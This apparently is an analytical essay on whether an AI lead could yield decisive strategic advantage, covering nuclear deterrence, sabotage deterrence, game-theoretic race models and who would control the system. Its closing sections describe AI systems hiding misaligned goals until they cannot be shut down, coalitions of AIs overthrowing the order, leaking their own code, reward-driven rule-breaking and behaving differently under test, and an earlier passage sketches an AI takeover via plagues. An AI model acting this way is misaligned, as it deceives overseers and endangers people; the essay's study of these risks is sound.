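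Matthew Barnett objects in a comment on the post that epidemics were the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his successor before Pizarro arrived, and the survivors fought a civil war over the throne. In Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

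Afonso's campaign is his best reply, because plague played no part in it. It is also the only one of the three in which the two sides had similar technology, which makes it the closest comparison to a race in which the follower also has advanced AI. In several battles, Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Portugal gained ports and a hold on trade but did not conquer the empires behind them. The Portuguese wanted only the ports, so the case doesn't show that they would have failed at more. Still, it is a precedent only for a valuable partial advantage, since the precedents for conquest are both wars against less advanced opponents.

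### Inventing weapons and building them

A country with better AI can design better drones, but it also has to manufacture thousands of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this objection from Ding and Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies changed warfare and think a country is unlikely to quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics may be progressing too slowly for AI to speed up weapons production.

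The speed of physical production severely limits a leader that has only a few months to act. At Davidson's estimate of a one-year doubling time for physical capital, a leader six months ahead could expand its factories by only about 40 per cent before the follower had equally good AI. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Even at one thousand per missile, defending against 300 missiles would take 300,000 interceptors.

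Software does not face this limit, because a leader can install better targeting or piloting programs on weapons it already has. An advantage in software could therefore arrive in time even if an advantage in factories would come too late. But the follower can update its own weapons just as quickly, so the leader's edge would depend on how much better its programs were.

The follower might also steal the leader's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale. A developer at the top level can withstand a determined operation by a well-resourced state, but AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. A follower that stole a finished model would close most of the gap at once if it had the chips and skill to run the model.

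### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

A follower with nuclear weapons can deter a leader without being able to win a war, as long as it can threaten more damage than the leader would accept. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain that this protection depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. To remove it, the leader would have to destroy the follower's whole arsenal at once, disable the command networks that relay launch orders, or shoot down the missiles launched in retaliation.

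Greater wealth alone does not remove a rival's ability to resist. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, which is ten times the gap Sytsma used as his benchmark for extreme divergence. Yet they have had little success in forcing North Korea to give way on matters it cares about.

Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, gives the example of a first strike that is 95 per cent effective. Such a strike would leave 15 warheads from an arsenal of 300. The table shows how much better the strike would have to be. It assumes that the leader has the same independent chance of destroying each warhead, and that its missile defences then stop nine in ten of the surviving warheads.

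| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left of 300 | Chance that none is left | Average number that get past missile defences | Chance that none gets past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically nil | 3 | 5% |
| 95% | 15 | Practically nil | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 0.03 | 97% |

Even with good missile defences, a 95 per cent effective strike leaves almost a four-in-five chance that at least one warhead gets through. Combining a strike with missile defences is more promising for the leader than either alone, which supports Aschenbrenner's view. But warheads do not survive or get destroyed independently, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 of them. If the rival has ten submarines at sea and the leader has a 95 per cent chance of finding each, there is a 40 per cent chance that the leader misses at least one.

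Nuclear strategists disagree about how many warheads it takes to deter a leader. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. American policy has long put more value on limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The required lead therefore depends partly on the losses a government would accept. Pimpale adds that a threat to his cities could not deter a dictator who cared nothing for his citizens.

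### Finding the weapons and stopping the missiles

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a country with a large lead could afford to watch the oceans with a dense network of satellites. Their radar would detect the wakes of moving submarines under some conditions, and their lasers could detect submarines up to 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The radar satellites could also search for the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles.

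Even a follower with much weaker AI could make a disarming strike harder, so the leader needs a larger lead to carry one out. Lalwani suggests covering roads with netting and building dummy launchers, and Winter-Levy suggests playing submarine recordings underwater. A state could also drive its launchers faster, which enlarges the area an attacker has to search but makes accidents more likely.

Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years. This forecast is less reassuring if AI speeds up research. At ten times the usual pace, 20 years of progress would take two years, and at a hundred times it would take about ten weeks.

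Missile defence has mostly failed because of cost. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, the leader could build more interceptors than its rival could build missiles.

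But that would be a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor cost about as much as the missile. The accounts he quotes from two rocket companies suggest that even a tenfold reduction would be difficult, because production makes up between 31 and 51 per cent of their spending. If AI made all their research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, because the price of components includes a lot of design and testing, and he thinks defence products have more room for savings than commercial ones.

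The example also assumes that the follower's costs don't fall. Suppose the leader cuts the cost of an interceptor tenfold, to $1 million, while a follower with slightly weaker AI cuts the cost of a missile threefold, to about $333,000. The leader would still spend three times as much to intercept each additional missile as the follower spends to build it. To break even, the leader would have to cut its costs by a factor ten times as large as the follower's, or thirtyfold in this case. A lead of a few months might produce such a difference during a very steep takeoff, but is very unlikely to at the present pace.

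### Attacking command networks

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to disable a rival's nuclear command. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct hit, so better targeting does not help much. But the networks that connect leaders with their weapons may have weaknesses that AI could find. Even an attack that only delayed the order to retaliate would give the attacker more time to hunt down submarines and launchers. Pimpale likewise thinks AI is more likely to confuse or delay early-warning systems than to take them over.

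Governments protect their nuclear command networks heavily and run several at once with different software. An attacker would probably need lasting access to them before striking, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Even destroying the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike automatically if its leaders were dead.

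The leader also can't rehearse on the real target, because the rehearsal might look like the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model of the rival's network, which would be only as accurate as the leader's knowledge of a very secret system. Nor could it rehearse an attack on every submarine at once. Suppose that simulations put the chance of destroying each warhead at 99 per cent, but the true figure is 90. In the table, the chance that no warhead gets through would then be 5 per cent instead of the expected 74. More capable AI could build better simulations, but it would still need accurate information about the rival's weapons and networks.

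### What a fast takeoff would change

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that a fast takeoff could change their conclusion. In their view, threatened states would be vulnerable for a time if AI gave the leader new military advantages faster than they could adapt. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the American navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. But the navy never tracked them well enough for a strike that would have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal.

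A new window might open without the follower noticing. The follower would see a huge satellite network or missile shield being built and have time to respond, but it might not notice that the leader had started using AI to analyse intelligence the leader already collected. Better analysis is therefore a more dangerous advantage than its modest hardware would suggest.

The leader would still have to trust its new capability enough to use it. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and whether he would launch hundreds of warheads based on that claim. Armed forces also need time to test new systems and retrain. Kokotajlo considers a lead of 0.3 to 3 years decisive, but this work could use up a lead at the lower end of that range. A leader could skip the testing and retraining, but it would then be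 gambling on an untested attack.

### Doing harm and gaining influence without domination

An actor can be very dangerous with much less than a decisive strategic advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a major strategic advantage as enough technological or other superiority to threaten the world with a catastrophe, meaning ten million deaths or more. By this definition, the governments with the largest nuclear arsenals already have one, and several actors can have one at once. A follower whose surviving warheads could kill ten million people also has a major strategic advantage, which keeps the leader's advantage from becoming decisive.

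Sotala mainly considers AI systems that act against people. He argues that such a system need not be superintelligent in every field, because one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, might be enough. In an earlier post, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, he suggests that even a small edge in one of these could let an AI dominate if attack is easier than defence. For example, an AI might release deadly plagues, then use legally purchased drone factories to take over what people had abandoned.

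He notes that defenders have to succeed every time, whereas an attacker needs to succeed only once. A disarming nuclear strike reverses this, because the attacker has to destroy or stop every warhead and the defender needs only a few to get through. So a small edge may be enough to cause a catastrophe but not to prevent retaliation.

An attacker that wants to rule afterwards must also be able to rebuild, and must spare whatever it depends on. If an AI needs electricity from power stations run by humans, killing those people would cut off its supply. Countries have avoided using engineered plagues against their enemies partly because the disease could spread back to their own people.

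Sotala argues that an AI might attack before it is able to dominate because waiting can be worse. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over if it acts now and a 40 per cent chance if it prepares for another year, but there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival moves first and ruins its plan. Waiting gives it only an 8 per cent chance of success, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail and may kill millions of people in the attempt. A government that thought its lead was about to disappear could be tempted to attack for the same reason.

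An actor can also gain lasting influence without attacking anyone. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are profitable and do the work well. People know this is risky, but by then too much depends on the systems to remove them. He classes this as a major strategic advantage. A company or country that supplied those systems and kept control of them would presumably hold much of the influence.

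A lead of a few months could also give a country great power over states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. The Gulf War is a reasonable comparison, at least for the fighting. But winning battles does not guarantee political control, as Winter-Levy points out, citing the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

A leader's advantage over a nuclear-armed rival would be greatest on issues the rival did not consider vital. Winter-Levy expects deterrence to protect a state's territory and its government's survival, because the state would risk nuclear war over them. It might not take that risk over trade terms, technical standards or influence in other countries, so a richer and better-armed leader could expect to get its way on many of these. To force a nuclear rival to give up its independence, the leader would need either a lead so wide that the rival's countermeasures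 no longer worked, or a new capability that the rival did not notice in time.

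## Would rivals allow it, and would the leader control what it had built?

A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage could try to stop the rival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this is one reason a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating. They start from two beliefs that make such a race attractive. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should expect a race to go badly, but they don't claim that either belief is true.

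Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence, and the Chinese government believes this will leave China at America's mercy. China can't wait until the system is finished, because by assumption China's nuclear weapons will then no longer protect it. It might strike American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

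If the project survives, the United States has to control a system that can defeat any army. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is to lose control, but they argue that if the first belief is true, losing control is worse and more likely. To be decisive, the system has to pull ahead of every other army and AI very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways to control it. And if the United States keeps control, the few people who operate the system will have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

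### Would a rival really attack?

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly went to war. This is weak evidence, because players who start a war in a game don't face the dangers of a real one.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's AI programme. Policymakers who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme. Missiles could destroy its data centres, but the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless. Still, the United States was willing to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again, especially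 if the other side's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

Suppose an attack on the leader's programme carries a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war, and the government considering it thinks nuclear war and foreign domination are equally bad. If the attack was certain to end the programme, it would make sense once the government put the chance of domination without an attack above 20 per cent. If the attack only halved that chance, the government would have to put it above 33 per cent.

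Joining a race takes much less conviction than attacking a rival. A country that sees a one-in-twenty chance that superintelligence will be decisive has a good reason to spend more on AI, but not to bomb a nuclear power. The spending also makes money if the idea turns out to be wrong. Katzke and Futerman treat awareness of superintelligence as something a government either has or lacks, so they overlook governments that take it seriously enough to race but not to attack. Their argument is much stronger for the last months of a race, when the evidence would be harder to dismiss.

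A war could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

### Would it notice in time?

A leader could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't know how far it had got. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely, because a rival could watch the project's data centres, electricity use, supply chains and researchers. They also describe a dilemma about security, since keeping foreign spies out would stop the follower from stealing results to keep up, but would also give it more reason to attack. Strict security would probably also concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

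But rivals who know that a project exists may not know how close it is to success. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. An intelligence explosion driven by better software would not require new buildings. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would become harder if developers needed far fewer chips or could spread their training over many sites. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and that tests of it are often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at similar evidence and disagree about which was ahead.

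Even a government that noticed might not decide what to do in time. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* describes how American policymakers have often foreseen the trends behind a crisis, failed to plan for the worst version of it, and then had to improvise. The Biden administration, for example, wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Russia until Russia invaded Ukraine. If the steep phase of a takeoff lasted three months, a government could easily spend all three debating what its intelligence agencies had found.

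This defence of the claim works only for a fast takeoff. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a leader could gain a decisive advantage by pulling away gradually, because the losing states would see it coming and could intervene long before then. Sytsma's slower runaways, which take ten years or more to reach a hundredfold gap, would give them plenty of time to do so.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, states would not make an aggressive bid for dominance because they would expect rivals to stop them by secretly interfering with their training runs or, if necessary, damaging their data centres.

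Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this arrangement is stable only while states can see and damage each other's projects. Each project would need security that stops terrorists but not foreign governments. They think states can probably see and damage each other's projects at present, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change.

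Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI made surveillance inside a project good enough to rule out secret sabotage, a rival might have to choose between giving up the threat and firing missiles at a data centre. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author works with RAND, argues that the threat isn't credible even now, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

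In Sytsma's model, early intervention worked best against self-reinforcing research, but a government that acted early would have to sabotage projects that might never have become dangerous.

### What the game models add

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. If they play only once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. Root describes this game as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by sabotaging a rival that cooperates. Its next best outcome is mutual cooperation, followed by mutual sabotage, and its worst is to cooperate while the rival sabotages it.

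*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple numerical example. A country loses 1 by building nuclear weapons, but can then take 2 from a country that has none. If both build them, each loses 1 and takes nothing from the other. The last column of the table subtracts another 2 from both countries whenever either one builds, an invented figure that represents accidents, misuse or war.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff | Payoff with shared harm of 2 |
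|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country builds | 1 | −1 |
| Both build | −1 | −3 |
| Only the rival builds | −2 | −4 |

Without the shared harm, each country is better off building, whatever the other does. With it, each country should do what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, holding back is better than building (0 rather than −1), and if the rival builds, building is better than holding back (−3 rather than −4). Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think a race to superintelligence is one.

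Root's later models support the same conclusion. Adding repeated play, pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" from AI breakthroughs makes the competition worse, while adding the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could make cooperation possible. The result for repeated play is surprising, because in game theory repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish each other for cheating. But the threat of punishment is a weak deterrent if one successful round of cheating could end the game.

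*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about trust. In its model, countries race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, as long as leading is less bad than following. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region". The last column of the table has the same feature, since a country loses 1 by building alone and 4 by being left behind. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. A bare promise may well fail for that reason. Katzke and Futerman rely instead on inspections, which also leave the payoffs unchanged but change what each country expects the other to do.

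How much a country must trust its rival before holding back depends on the stakes. With the payoffs in the last column, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If the shared harm is 4, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. But if the winner could take 10 from the loser instead of 2, the shared harm would have to exceed 9 before holding back made sense at all. The prospect of a decisive advantage raises both the prize and the danger, so it doesn't by itself make cooperation rational.

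In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, a country needs strong assurance about its rival before it will hold back from building superintelligence. The country thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't. If it considers loss of control and foreign domination equally bad, it will build unless it becomes more than 90 per cent sure that its rival won't. If it also counted the risks of war and a coup, and put the total risk of building at 40 per cent, that threshold would fall to 60 per cent. Katzke and Futerman are right that inspections needn't be perfect, but on the first set of figures inspections would have to be very good.

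### Preparing for a rival's lead

A country might not need to stop its rival if it could withstand the rival's advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States take this approach by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it.

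In an interview published by RAND (2026), Frelinger and Mueller compare AI development to shooting unmapped rapids, where staying upright matters more than speed. Their precedent is the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. In the 1950s, both superpowers feared a surprise attack that could disarm them. By the late 1960s, their arsenals were much better able to survive one, so neither had to act at once in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller think the belief in a winner-takes-all race is itself destabilizing, because each side acts on guesses about what the other's AI will do.

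Resilience would also increase the lead a rival needs to dominate, and it doesn't depend on detecting an intelligence explosion. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests that small advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge, because a country that copes better with AI accidents keeps more of the benefits of AI.

The strategy doesn't slow the rival's research, though, so a country that relied on it would need its defences to keep working as the gap widened. That is plausible against a rival months ahead at today's pace, but much less plausible if those months include the steep phase of a takeoff. The nuclear precedent also depended on both sides having forces that could survive a first strike. If the United States became resilient by building missile defences that weakened China's deterrent, China would have more reason to strike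 early.

### Can the leader spend its lead on safety?

People who favour a race often say that a large lead would give the winner time to make its systems safe. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, finds some support for this in a game model. In the model, a team with a large enough advantage can sometimes choose the level of safety that would be best for society and still win, while a team with a close competitor may have to accept less safety.

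But the leader can't use the same months for both safety and dominance. Suppose it is seven months ahead and uses four of them to test its systems while the follower keeps working. On the hyperbola used earlier for AI capability, its advantage a quarter of a month before the explosion's theoretical end would fall from 29-fold to 13-fold. That may still be enough for dominance, but a leader that started only four months ahead would lose its entire lead by doing the same testing.

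Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that knows about the race may refrain from attacking if it thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race must be close, which leaves no time for safety. A lead that left enough time for safety would also frighten the rival. The leader could avoid this by hiding its lead, but if its rivals were also hiding their progress, it wouldn't know how long it could spend on safety without being overtaken. Barnett and Scher list how to measure America's lead as an open research question.

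The leader could get more safety research done each month by having its AI systems do it. This would help a lot if the systems were trustworthy, but the leader would need the research because nobody yet knew whether they were.

### Who would hold the advantage?

A company, a project leader or one part of the security services, rather than the leading country's government, might control the system and benefit from it. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. A race adds to the danger because the project has to work quickly and in secret, which makes democratic oversight difficult. They suggest the system itself would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Barnett and Scher also list avoiding an authoritarian power grab among the challenges an American national project would have to overcome,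 and they favour an international halt instead.

Kokotajlo bases his idea that a company could take over its government from inside on a broader point in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that small groups commonly gain control of much larger ones. An American company that succeeded would control a quarter of the world economy and a large nuclear arsenal. Like Cortés, who relied on native allies, it would not have to outproduce anyone to gain that power.

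But a company that captured a government would gain only that government's position in the world. It would still face the other nuclear powers, which might find the company more alarming than the government it replaced. Officials could also nationalise the company before it took control. Kokotajlo's point is therefore more relevant to who would end up with a country's advantage than to how anyone could gain an advantage over every country.

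Kokotajlo usually imagines that AI systems the company built or bought already control it. In a comment on the review, he describes powerful AI systems joining together to overthrow the existing order, much as people do in a coup. If the leader's and the follower's systems were in the same coalition, it would hardly matter which country had been ahead.

A developer benefits from its system's abilities only if it controls how the system uses them. Rendall and colleagues explain why it might not have that control. Training rewards a system for what it does, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so developers may not know which goal the system has learned. Whatever the goal is, more power and resources will usually help to achieve it. A system whose goals differ from its developer's would therefore have a reason to hide those goals until nobody could shut it down. Once it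 could defeat every army, it would not need to hand over the benefits to its developer.

An AI system that its developer did not control might even give away the developer's lead. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that such a system could send its own code and engineering instructions to weaker foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A project could lose its secrets this way even if it had kept out every foreign spy.

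Some evidence suggests that developers don't fully control their current systems. Rendall and colleagues report that AI systems have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of a reward, and they cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. However, breaking rules to score well on a task is very different from trying to take over the world.

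Experts remain divided. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Others have suggested that a superintelligence would adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligence leads to moral insight, and that a system might understand what is right without acting on it.
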